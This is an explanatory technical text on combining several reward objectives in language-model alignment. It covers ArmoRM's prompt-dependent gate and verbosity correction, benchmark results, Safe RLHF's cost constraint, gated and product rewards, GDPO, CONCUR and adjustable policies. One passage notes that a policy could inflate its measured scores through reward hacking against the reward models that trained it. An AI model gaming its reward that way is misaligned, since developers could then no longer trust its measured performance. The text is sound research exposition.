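This example uses two objectives and omits the correction. Response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and response B scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety.

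| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

With the same scores, A ranks higher if the prompt asks how to sharpen a chisel and the gate outputs the weights in the top row, but B ranks higher if the prompt asks which cleaning products react with each other and the gate outputs the weights in the bottom row. The ranking flips where the weight on helpfulness is exactly 0.6.

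Each objective contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the two responses' scores on it, so the weights alone don't explain a choice. In the top row, helpfulness contributes $0.8\times(0.9-0.5)=+0.32$ to A's lead and safety contributes $0.2\times(0.3-0.9)=-0.12$, so A leads by 0.20. If the two responses were equally helpful, helpfulness would contribute nothing despite its weight of 0.8.

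Wang and colleagues trained the gate on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, keeping the backbone and the linear layer frozen. They used the Bradley-Terry loss, but multiplied the difference between the two responses' totals by a scale $\gamma$ that they learned along with the gate. They needed the scale because the ratings run from 0 to 1 and the weights sum to one, so two totals seldom differ by more than 1. Since $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, a model without $\gamma$ could hardly predict any choice with more than 73% confidence. They started $\gamma$ at 100, where a difference of 0.02 gives a probability of 0.88. Training the gate took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor.

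Ratings determine the scores, but nobody labelled the right weights for any prompt. The gate learns the weights only from which response people chose, and very different weights can lead to the same choice. If people prefer B in the example, the weight on helpfulness must be below 0.6, but 0.5 and 0.1 fit equally well. With 19 objectives, some of them near-duplicates, the weights can vary much more. Moving weight from HelpSteer's helpfulness to UltraFeedback's should barely change the totals if the two scores usually agree, so the data give little reason to prefer one division over another.

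### The verbosity correction

The gate's weights are never negative, so it cannot cancel the objectives' shared correlation with verbosity by subtracting one objective from another, and any mixture would favour wordy answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score $r_v$ from each objective,

$$r'_i=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_v,$$

and chose $\lambda_i$ so that $r'_i$ and $r_v$ have zero correlation on the UltraFeedback responses. With Pearson correlation, the ordinary kind, this means setting the covariance to zero:

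$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_i-\lambda_i r_v,\;r_v)=\operatorname{Cov}(r_i,r_v)-\lambda_i\operatorname{Var}(r_v)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r_i,r_v)}{\operatorname{Var}(r_v)}.$$

This is the slope of the line that best predicts the objective from verbosity, and $r'_i$ is what remains after subtracting that prediction. Suppose the helpfulness score has a standard deviation of 0.20, verbosity has one of 0.15, and their correlation is 0.6. The covariance is $0.6\times0.20\times0.15=0.018$ and the variance of verbosity is $0.15^2=0.0225$, so $\lambda_i=0.018/0.0225=0.8$. Wang and colleagues, however, used Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the two scores instead of their values. There is no such formula for $\lambda_i$ with Spearman correlation, so one has to search for it numerically.

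The correction changes what the gate's weights mean. Substituting $r'_i$ into the final score gives

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i(x,y)\;-\;\Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\,\lambda_i\Big)\,r_v(x,y).$$

The bracket acts as a negative weight on verbosity. It does not appear among the gate's outputs, and it varies with the prompt because the $g_i(x)$ do. (The verbosity objective itself drops out, since the Pearson rule sets its own $\lambda$ to 1.)

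If $\lambda$ is 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety in the example of the two responses, gate weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a hidden weight on verbosity of $-(0.64+0.02)=-0.66$. Gate weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give $-(0.16+0.08)=-0.24$. On the chisel prompt, A led by 0.20 before the correction. If A has a verbosity score of 0.8 and B has one of 0.4, A's extra verbosity lowers its score by $0.66\times0.4=0.264$ relative to B's, so B ends up ahead by 0.064. Someone who looked only at the ratings and the gate's weights would wrongly conclude that ArmoRM scored A higher.

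A developer can make the numbers add up correctly by printing the hidden weight next to the others. Wang and colleagues nearly do this in their architecture diagram, which shows a coefficient of −0.2, apparently on verbosity, although a softmax cannot output a negative number. Printing the corrected scores also works, but A's "helpfulness" is then 0.26 instead of 0.9, and it measures helpfulness relative to what one would expect from an answer that wordy.

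The weights are hard to interpret however they are printed, because the gate learned them from the corrected scores. Shifting weight between objectives therefore also changes how heavily ArmoRM penalises verbosity. On prompts where people preferred long answers, training could have moved weight from helpfulness to safety simply because safety has the smaller $\lambda$. A large safety weight on a harmless prompt may then reflect a preference for long answers. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

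The correction also does not guarantee that the final score is free of verbosity bias. If every $r'_i$ has zero covariance with $r_v$, so does any sum of them with fixed weights. But the gate's weights change from prompt to prompt, and zero covariance across the whole dataset does not imply zero covariance on, say, the coding prompts. The correction also targets only $r_v$, which is a linear layer's estimate of a HelpSteer rating, not a word count. And it removes credit for anything that varies with verbosity, including useful content such as a worked example that makes an answer both longer and better.

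### What the gate added on RewardBench

*RewardBench* (2024), the benchmark that Nvidia used for its HelpSteer2 models, has 2,985 pairs of responses, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Some pair working code with buggy code, some answer requests that a model should or should not refuse, and some are pairs that its makers chose to mislead a judge. The overall score averages four main categories and gives half weight to a fifth, which consists of older preference datasets. Wang and colleagues reported ArmoRM's accuracy in June 2024, and their November version adds a run that applies a single set of 19 weights to every prompt. They learned these weights from the same training pairs as ArmoRM, with the same verbosity correction.

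| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model that supplied the backbone (8B) | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| ArmoRM with fixed weights (8B) | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| ArmoRM with the gate (8B) | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Nvidia's HelpSteer2 model (340B) | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 |

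ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher than the model that supplied its backbone, and 4.1 of those points came from adding the gate. Splitting the reward into 19 objectives and recombining them with fixed weights improved Reasoning by 6 points but made Chat Hard slightly worse. Adding the gate then raised Chat Hard by 14.5 points and Reasoning by another 4.8, but lowered Chat by 2.5 points from the backbone's nearly perfect score.

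The fixed-weight run is a fair test of whether weights should depend on the prompt, since the two versions differ in nothing else. It doesn't show that the *named* objectives matter. Testing that would require training an ordinary one-number output, or a gate over 19 arbitrary directions, on the same features and the same million pairs. Those pairs included 80,000 on step-by-step mathematics and 50,000 on code, which could account for much of the early gain in Reasoning even without named objectives. Wang and colleagues also didn't run ArmoRM without the verbosity correction, or check whether the gate gives safety a large weight on dangerous prompts. They measured accuracy, so only the model's design supports the claim that the weights explain the scores.

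ArmoRM's near-tie with a model forty times larger depends partly on which test sets the average includes. Nvidia's figures for HelpSteer2 leave out the prior sets, on which its models do poorly. On the four main categories alone, ArmoRM averages 90.8 and the 340B model 92.0. The best 70-billion-parameter model in HelpSteer2-Preference had passed both on this measure by that October.

RewardBench scores also became less informative as developers competed on the benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues had no other benchmark to use, and they list this as a limitation of their work, along with the restriction to English.

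### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. Each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, apart from a small category with several right answers, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had typed to chatbots, and the team checked that none of the prompts appears in twenty common tests of language models. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Scores on the two benchmarks are correlated for the models the team trained, but less so for other models, which suggests that developers had tuned those to the first benchmark.

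Three of the six categories (mathematics, safety and staying on topic) revise old ones. The others test whether a reward model can detect subtle factual errors, check that an answer follows an exact instruction such as "answer without the letter u", and give equally good answers similar scores. A prompt in the last category, "Ties", might be to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score all seven colours above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that scores "red" far above "green" would needlessly train a policy to give less varied answers.

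Neither benchmark is a good test of whether a gate sets sensible priorities, and Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided the question in RewardBench 2. For the exact-instruction prompts, they took all four responses from the same language model, because they could not say whether a poor answer that obeys the instruction is better than a good one that ignores it. They also removed instructions that badly damaged the answer, and left out types of safety prompt on which people disagree about what a model should do. These choices make the labels trustworthy, but the remaining prompts have the same right answer under almost any reasonable weighting, whereas prompt-dependent weights matter most when an answer that is good on one objective is bad on another.

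ArmoRM does not appear in Malik and colleagues' table of leading models, where scores range from 84.1 down to 72.5. They evaluated more than 100 reward models, so ArmoRM may have scored too low to be listed, or they may not have tested it. Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 8 billion parameters like ArmoRM but outputs a single score, ranks first with 84.1. Two versions of LMUnit, a language model that acts as a judge, follow with 82.1 and 80.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general chatbot prompted to judge, scored 79.5.

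Malik and colleagues also trained 120 plain Bradley-Terry models to see what makes a good one, and found that the starting network mattered a great deal. With the same preference data, the best reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, while the best built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The 7.9-point gap between the two Llama 3.1 8B versions is larger than the 5.4 points that ArmoRM's whole design added on the older benchmark. The choice of starting network matters especially for ArmoRM because its training leaves that network unchanged.

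### Using a strong reward model on someone else's policy

RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model will perform in best-of-$n$ sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score.

The results differed under reinforcement learning. The policy, Tulu 3 8B, averaged 54.1 on nine tests before it was trained with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 all brought it to around 60, so a higher benchmark score made no visible difference within that range. Three reward models built on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama scored higher on the benchmark, between 69 and 73, yet the policies they trained reached only 54.5 to 56.4. Tulu and the instruction-tuned Llama both descend from Llama 3.1 8B,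 so sharing a base model with the policy does not ensure that a reward model will train it well. The prompts in the preference data also mattered. Reward models built on Tulu but trained on data with other prompts brought the policy to 57.0 and 58.5.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own policy's network instead of downloading the finished model. The released ArmoRM is tied to one Llama-3 backbone, so anyone who uses it to train an unrelated policy runs the risk they describe. Repeating ArmoRM's recipe takes unusually little compute. Once a developer has a Bradley-Terry model on the right network, the rest is a linear regression and a few minutes of training for the gate. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, and none with several objectives, so it is unknown how much a rebuilt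 ArmoRM would gain.

RewardBench 2 has become a standard test and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses both benchmarks but drops the Ties category because its judges must name one best response.

### ArmoRM in later research

At least one newer design keeps the gate but drops the named objectives. In *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), the gate controls how much different parts of a response count toward the score. Most reward models compute the score from the features at the last token. This works when quality depends on a final answer, but those features may barely reflect an error in the middle of a long text. AdaJudge computes one score from the last token, another from the average over the response, and a third from a weighted average, and its gate mixes the three. The researchers trained it on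 40,500 human comparisons from HelpSteer3. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the backbone, accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that tries to separate substance from style, rose from 67.3 with the last token alone to 71.1. That comparison also includes extra layers that AdaJudge adds to the backbone, so the gain can't be attributed to the gate alone. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the same model scored 43.0, which is worse than guessing.

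A developer can use AdaJudge's weights to see which part of the text a score came from, but not which quality it reflects. Its gate also takes features of the response as input, while ArmoRM's takes only the prompt. ArmoRM therefore always applies the same weights to two answers to the same prompt. In AdaJudge, each answer can change the weights applied to it, so the difference between two totals no longer reduces to a weighted sum of the differences between scores. All 19 of ArmoRM's scores come from one pass through one network, so Miao and colleagues are mistaken when they describe it as one of several computationally intensive systems that pool the outputs of independent models.

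Other researchers use ArmoRM off the shelf and look only at its total score. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search*, wanted to remove personal details from a message before it goes to an online service. Their program tries deleting each sensitive phrase or replacing it with something vaguer, rates each rewrite with ArmoRM's total score, and stops once a rewrite passes a threshold. They also tried a reward that measures privacy directly, and a combination of the two. None of ArmoRM's 19 objectives concerns privacy, so its score measures only general quality. Its penalty on verbosity could also bias the search towards deletion, and nobody would notice this from the total alone.

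Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, study what happens when a developer trains a policy on one group's preferences and then deploys it to people with different ones. Their method trains the policy for the worst case among all preference distributions within a set distance of the training data. To test it, they need many populations whose priorities they know exactly, so they use different mixtures of ArmoRM's objectives to simulate them. They report that their method beats earlier ones on mixtures that were not used in training. ArmoRM replaces people here, much as a large reward model did in Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimisation. If two of its objectives mostly track the same thing, shifting weight from one to the other may hardly change which responses win, even though the simulated population's priorities have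 nominally changed.

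## Trading one objective against another

ArmoRM sets new weights for each prompt but still ranks the responses to that prompt by a weighted sum. Some responses that people might reasonably prefer cannot rank first under any choice of weights, so researchers have tried other ways of turning several scores into one decision.

### What a weighted sum cannot select

One response dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A response is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate dominates it. Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in three ways, with these scores for helpfulness and safety:

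- A scores (1, 0): a complete answer that ignores a serious danger.
- B scores (0, 1): a flat refusal.
- C scores (0.4, 0.4): a partial answer with some precautions.

Suppose A, B and C have helpfulness and safety scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). All three are Pareto-optimal, since each scores higher than each of the others on some objective. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety, the totals are $w$ for A, $1-w$ for B and 0.4 for C. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so C never has the highest total. On a graph of the two scores, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects a point below that line. If C scored (0.6, 0.6), it would lie above the line and have the highest total for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

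This matters if one judges a policy by each answer rather than by its average scores. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both objectives, so someone who cares only about averages loses nothing by using a weighted sum. But half of that policy's users get a dangerous answer and the other half get a useless one.

A KL penalty softens the effect. With equal weights, $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that is equally likely to give each answer, the optimal policy gives C about 16% of the time and A and B about 42% each. C still can't become the most likely answer unless the starting model already favoured it.

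### A constraint with a learned multiplier

Instead of giving safety a weight, a developer can require a minimum level of it and maximise helpfulness within that limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this idea to language models. Their annotators first marked each response as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The other labels trained a cost model $c(x,y)$, which gives higher numbers to more harmful responses, with the loss

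$$\mathcal L_C=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful of the two responses, and each $s$ is $+1$ for a response marked harmful and $-1$ for one marked safe. The first term is the usual comparison loss, which leaves the zero point of the cost scale undetermined. The other two terms fix it by pushing the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below. This makes a limit such as "cost at most 0" meaningful.

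Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. That is hard to guarantee for a network that can produce any text, so they constrained the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\;J_R(\pi)=\mathbb E[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb E[c(x,y)]+d\le 0,$$

where the developer sets $d$ to make the limit stricter or looser. The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a constraint:

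$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,J_C(\pi)\big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight of harm relative to helpfulness, and training adjusts it along with the policy. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the update as $\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\pi_k)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $J_C(\pi_k)$ is how far the policy exceeds the harm limit. If $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $\lambda$ rises to about 1.05 when the policy exceeds the limit by 0.5 and falls to about 0.95 when it is 0.5 inside the limit. The policy's update then divides both the helpfulness and harm terms by $1+\lambda$, so they have equal weight at $\lambda=1$, and harm has three quarters of the weight at $\lambda=3$.

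Each policy update still uses a weighted sum, and the averaged constraint has the same weakness. If every answer in the example must score at least 0.4 for safety, C is the most helpful answer allowed. If only the average must reach 0.4, the best policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Its average helpfulness is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for C, but 60% of its answers have a safety score of zero.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds, after which human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful. Those rounds also added prompts from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers), so the improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier. Their comparison of the multiplier with a fixed ratio between the two objectives is a better test of its effect. They report that the fixed ratio handled the conflict less well.

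Later methods address both the averaging of costs and the amount of training required. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has to train three models (reward, cost and policy) and proposes a version of DPO to avoid this burden. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports that HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and that RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

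### Gates and products

A gate pays out one reward only if another reaches a minimum $t$. If $r_1$ is the score that must come first and $r_2$ is the other, the gated reward is

$$\tilde r_2=\begin{cases}r_2 & \text{if } r_1\ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a minimum of 0.4 for safety, the gated helpfulness scores of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.4, so C wins. But developers often add the safety score $r_1$ to the total, which makes the totals 0, 1 and 0.8, so B, the flat refusal, wins. To prevent this, the developer would have to stop rewarding safety above the minimum.

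A gate also makes the reward change abruptly at the threshold. A response with a safety score of 0.39 gets no reward for helpfulness, just like one with a score of 0. If most of a policy's responses fail the gate early in training, the reward hardly varies and the policy has little to learn from.

Multiplying scores avoids the cliff. The geometric mean of the scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$, one of the rules that Williams tried, falls to zero when any score does, and it also selects C in the example. Near zero, however, it becomes extremely sensitive: the derivative of its logarithm with respect to $s_i$ is $1/(m s_i)$, which grows without limit as $s_i$ shrinks. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, met this problem when they trained a model to answer searches on the social platform RedNote. They computed one factor from scores for requirements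 such as factual grounding and correct format, and multiplied it by a weighted average $U$ of less critical qualities such as conciseness:

$$R=B_\delta\,U,\qquad B_\delta=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^m\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^{1/m}.$$

The small constant $\delta$ keeps the sensitivity below $1/(m\delta)$, but it also gives some reward to a response that completely fails a requirement, and that reward rises sharply with the number of requirements. Suppose $\delta=0.01$ and a response fails one requirement completely but satisfies the rest. $B_\delta$ is about 0.10 with two requirements and about 0.63 with ten, so with ten, a response with a disqualifying fault keeps almost two thirds of its reward. A developer who adds requirements to make the system safer therefore weakens each one unless the exponent also changes.

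In a live test, Wu and colleagues' system raised the rate at which users properly read an answer by 1.03% and cut repeat searches by 2.81%. The test compared it with RedNote's previous system, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the gate.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, compared several rules on the same responses. They train a model for emotional support conversations that include images, and they score five things: how well the model reads the image, the user's emotion and the user's situation, whether it chooses a suitable support strategy, and how good the final reply is. Their rule averages the three scores for understanding and multiplies the result by the other two:

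$$R=\frac{r_{\text{image}}+r_{\text{emotion}}+r_{\text{situation}}}{3}\;\cdot\;r_{\text{strategy}}\;\cdot\;r_{\text{reply}}.$$

Suppose one response scores 0.9 on everything except strategy, where it scores 0.2, and another scores 0.6 on everything. An equal-weight average gives the first 0.76 and the second 0.60. Ren and colleagues' rule gives them 0.16 and 0.22, which reverses their order.

Each rule picked the best quarter of 1,829 responses to 369 prompts. A picked response counted as a critical failure if its strategy or reply score was in the bottom quarter of all responses.

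| Rule | Critical failures among picks | Mean strategy score | Mean reply score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scores | 2.4% | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0% | 0.313 | 0.317 |
| Lowest of the five | 0.0% | 0.314 | 0.311 |
| Gated product | 0.0% | 0.343 | 0.346 |

The average let through 11 critical failures among 457 picks, while the gated product, the geometric mean and the minimum let through none. The test therefore supports rules that limit how much a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another, but it doesn't support the gated product over the other two. The gated product has the highest mean scores for strategy and reply, but the comparison favours it because it multiplies the total by those two scores.

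Reinforcement learning instead compares responses to the same prompt and reinforces the best one, even if all are poor. A critical failure received the strongest reinforcement on 14.9% of prompts under the average and on 11.1% under the gate, a much smaller improvement than one would expect from the table. Ren and colleagues also trained a policy without the gate. It did somewhat worse on an empathy measure where lower is better (0.406 versus 0.364) and slightly better on BLEU-2, which counts words shared with a reference reply.

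### Scores on different scales

All these rules assume the scores are comparable. Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness score between 0 and 1 to a brevity score between 0 and 100. A response with scores of 0.9 and 40 totals 40.9, and one with scores of 0.2 and 60 totals 60.2. Brevity almost entirely determines the ranking, even though the developer weighted both objectives equally.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, rescales rewards during training. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and calculates how many standard deviations each response's reward is above or below the group's mean. This number, the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the response. With several objectives, developers usually add the rewards first and standardise the sum, so an objective with a large range still dominates.

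*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies another fault with standardising the sum. For example, a group might have two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two objectives. If the first response achieves neither objective and the second achieves one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second instead achieves both, the totals are 0 and 2. Standardising gives advantages of $-0.71$ and $+0.71$ in both cases, so the policy learns no more from a response that achieves both objectives than from one that achieves only one.

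GDPO standardises each objective $k$ within the group before adding:

$$A=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}.$$

The advantages are now $\pm0.71$ in the first group and $\pm1.41$ in the second. Rescaling again across the whole batch stops the advantages from growing as developers add objectives. Units no longer matter, because multiplying a score by 100 also multiplies its standard deviation by 100. Subtracting the group's mean also removes any offset that depends on the prompt.

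On a competition mathematics exam, Liu and colleagues' method raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another compared with GRPO, while keeping more responses short. They also found that weights often fail to have their intended effect. When one objective, such as brevity, is much easier than another, such as correctness, the policy tends to maximise the easy one even if the developer gives the hard one a larger weight. Rewarding the easy objective only after the hard one reaches a threshold worked better than raising the hard one's weight.

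Such a gate is supposed to put correctness first, but combining it with separate standardisation can penalise a correct answer that is slightly too long more than a wrong one. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a group of eight correct answers to a mathematics problem, seven with the same length score and one scoring 0.01 lower. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns this difference into a penalty of 2.47. If instead four answers are correct with full length scores and four are wrong, each wrong answer gets a penalty of only 1.87 from both objectives together.

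CONCUR adjusts the standardised secondary scores as little as possible so that a response with a higher main score never gets a lower secondary score. Its default version, CONCUR-T, also gives equal secondary scores to all responses that reach the main objective's maximum. Leng and colleagues trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, and averaged the results over 15 benchmarks. The table includes GEOMA, which is designed to maximise a product of the objectives' gains, so it is close to a geometric mean.

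| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.7 | 57.9 | 55.3 |
| GDPO | 54.3 | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| GEOMA | 53.8 | 56.7 | 52.9 |
| CONCUR-T | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.1 |

GDPO beat GRPO on only one of the three models, so its advantage in Liu and colleagues' experiments does not extend to every mixture of tasks. GEOMA scored below both on all three, so a product that works well for ranking fixed responses may not help in training. CONCUR-T gained most in mathematics, where it ignores length differences among correct answers. As a result, correct mathematics answers scored lower on length at the end of training than at the start. Removing all the gated rewards improved mathematics on Qwen3-4B by 7.9 points over GDPO but lowered writing by 5.3. Most of the gated rewards concerned length, so the results may differ for pairs such as helpfulness and safety.

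### A strict order of priority

A developer who never wants to trade correctness for brevity can rank the objectives and use a lower one only to break ties on those above it. Response $y$ beats $y'$ in this lexicographic order if, for some $k$,

$$r_i(y)=r_i(y')\;\text{ for all } i<k,\qquad r_k(y)>r_k(y').$$

Ranking objectives by strict priority works when the first objective is yes-or-no, such as a correct final answer, because ties are common and the next objective can break them. With continuous scores, exact ties almost never happen, so an answer with a safety score of 0.901 ranks above one with 0.900 even if it is useless. In the example with three candidates, putting safety first selects the refusal, and putting helpfulness first selects the dangerous answer.

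Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, avoid the need for exact ties by finding the first objective that a response fails. They train specialist models for objectives such as correctness, sound reasoning and conciseness. A student model then writes a solution, and the program checks the objectives in order of priority. If the answer is wrong, the student learns from the correctness specialist. If the answer is right but the reasoning is poor, it learns from the reasoning specialist. It can learn from the conciseness specialist only if the solution passes both of those checks. If the solution passes every check, the student barely changes.

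A response fails a yes-or-no objective if it scores below the maximum, and a continuous objective if it scores below the average for that prompt. Some responses therefore fail a continuous objective even when all of them are good, unless their scores are identical, and this leaves fewer examples for lower-priority objectives. At each token, the method also removes any part of a specialist's correction that conflicts with the corrections of higher-priority specialists. Jang and colleagues describe this per-token removal as a local heuristic without a guarantee about the final policy.

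They tested the method on competition mathematics with a model of about 30 billion parameters. With two specialists, the student kept all of the first specialist's gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and acquired 46.9% of the second's gain in conciseness. With four, it kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and reasoning correctness, compared with about 57% for the next best method. The other methods included GDPO with up to 25 times as much weight on correctness and a reward that counted other qualities only when the answer was correct. Training the specialists first requires extra computation, and the last objective in the order still gets less than half of the gain a specialist achieves.

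### Changing the priorities of a trained policy

Adjusting the objective weights in a reward model changes how it ranks responses, but doesn't change a policy already trained with it, because the policy is a separate network. If a hospital doubles ArmoRM's weight on safety, the scores change immediately, but the hospital's chatbot answers as before until someone retrains it.

Some methods adjust the trade-off at inference time, without retraining the policy. With best-of-$n$ sampling, changing the weights on the objectives immediately changes which of the $n$ responses users see, but the choice is limited to responses the policy generates. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also leaves the policy frozen and sets the balance between reward and cost during generation.

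Alternatively, a developer can train policies in advance for the priorities that users may choose. Training a separate policy for each set of weights quickly becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three, and 1,001 for five. Researchers proposed four ways to avoid this in 2023 and early 2024.

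SteerLM, from Nvidia, trains one policy by supervised fine-tuning on responses labelled with ratings for several attributes. The prompt includes these ratings, so the policy learns what responses with different ratings look like. A user can then request high helpfulness and low verbosity by writing those values into the prompt. The values are target levels, not weights, so a user may request a combination that no response can achieve. The SteerLM paper reports that human and automatic evaluators preferred its responses to those of many models trained with RLHF.

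Rewarded Soups trains one specialist policy per objective, all from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters. If $\theta_k$ is the list of parameters of specialist $k$, a user with weights $w_k$ gets the policy

$$\theta(w)=\sum_k w_k\,\theta_k.$$

The method relies on the empirical finding that networks fine-tuned from the same starting point often still work after their parameters are mixed this way. Changing the weights on the objectives requires no training, and adding an objective requires only one more specialist. But if every user wants different weights, the service has to compute a new set of parameters for each request.

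Directional Preference Alignment, which several of ArmoRM's developers proposed in February 2024, represents the user's priorities as a direction, which is a list of weights whose squares add up to one, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for another objective. The prompt includes this direction. During training, the policy writes several responses, a multi-objective reward model scores them, and the policy learns to imitate those with the highest weighted sum for that direction. In tests on Mistral-7B, changing the weights adjusted the balance between helpfulness and verbosity, and the policy remained competitive with DPO.

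Rewards-in-Context, from the same month, puts desired reward values into the prompt, much as SteerLM does with ratings. It trains one policy by repeated supervised fine-tuning and keeps responses that score well on several objectives.

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, compared two of these methods, Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context, with a new one, MO-ODPO. It trains one policy with weights in the prompt, and each training step works as follows:

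1. The program draws random weights that add up to one and writes them in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
2. The current policy writes two responses.
3. A separate reward model for each objective scores both responses without seeing the weights.
4. The program adds up the scores with the chosen weights and labels the response with the higher total as preferred.
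5. The policy learns from this pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

The same two responses can get opposite labels under different weights, just as ArmoRM's ranking can flip between prompts. Because the inputs for these two examples differ only in the weights stated in the prompt, the policy can reduce its loss on both only by using the weights. A user can then change the weights in the prompt without further training, but adding a new objective requires training the policy again.

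Gupta and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 models on two tradeoffs: helpfulness against harmlessness in conversations, and completeness against factual accuracy in summaries. They plotted the average rewards at 11 settings of the weights. MO-ODPO's curve dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a policy trained by reinforcement learning with weights in the prompt. It did not dominate a version of Rewarded Soups that used specialists trained with online DPO. That version scored higher at the extremes but made worse compromises between them, because each specialist did badly on the objective it had not learned. Rewards-in-Context responded to its settings early in training and then stopped improving.

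These curves use the same reward models that trained the policies, so a policy could improve its curve through reward hacking. In a separate check, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, another Google model, compared responses, and MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than its competitors'. No people judged the responses, and both tasks had only two objectives.

How the program draws the weights also affects whether the policy can balance the objectives. When the program favoured extreme weights on the conversation task, the policy learned to be either helpful or harmless, but not a mix of the two. On the summary task, favouring balanced weights led the policy to write much the same summary whatever the user asked for. The right setting therefore has to be found separately for each task.

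MO-ODPO still labels every pair with a weighted sum, so making the weights adjustable does not remove the limits of weighted sums. Jang and colleagues' method follows a strict order of priority and kept more of the highest-priority gains than Rewarded Soups in their tests, but users cannot change the order the developer sets during training. Adjustable policies also rely on users knowing their weights, and estimating these from a person's choices is a separate problem.

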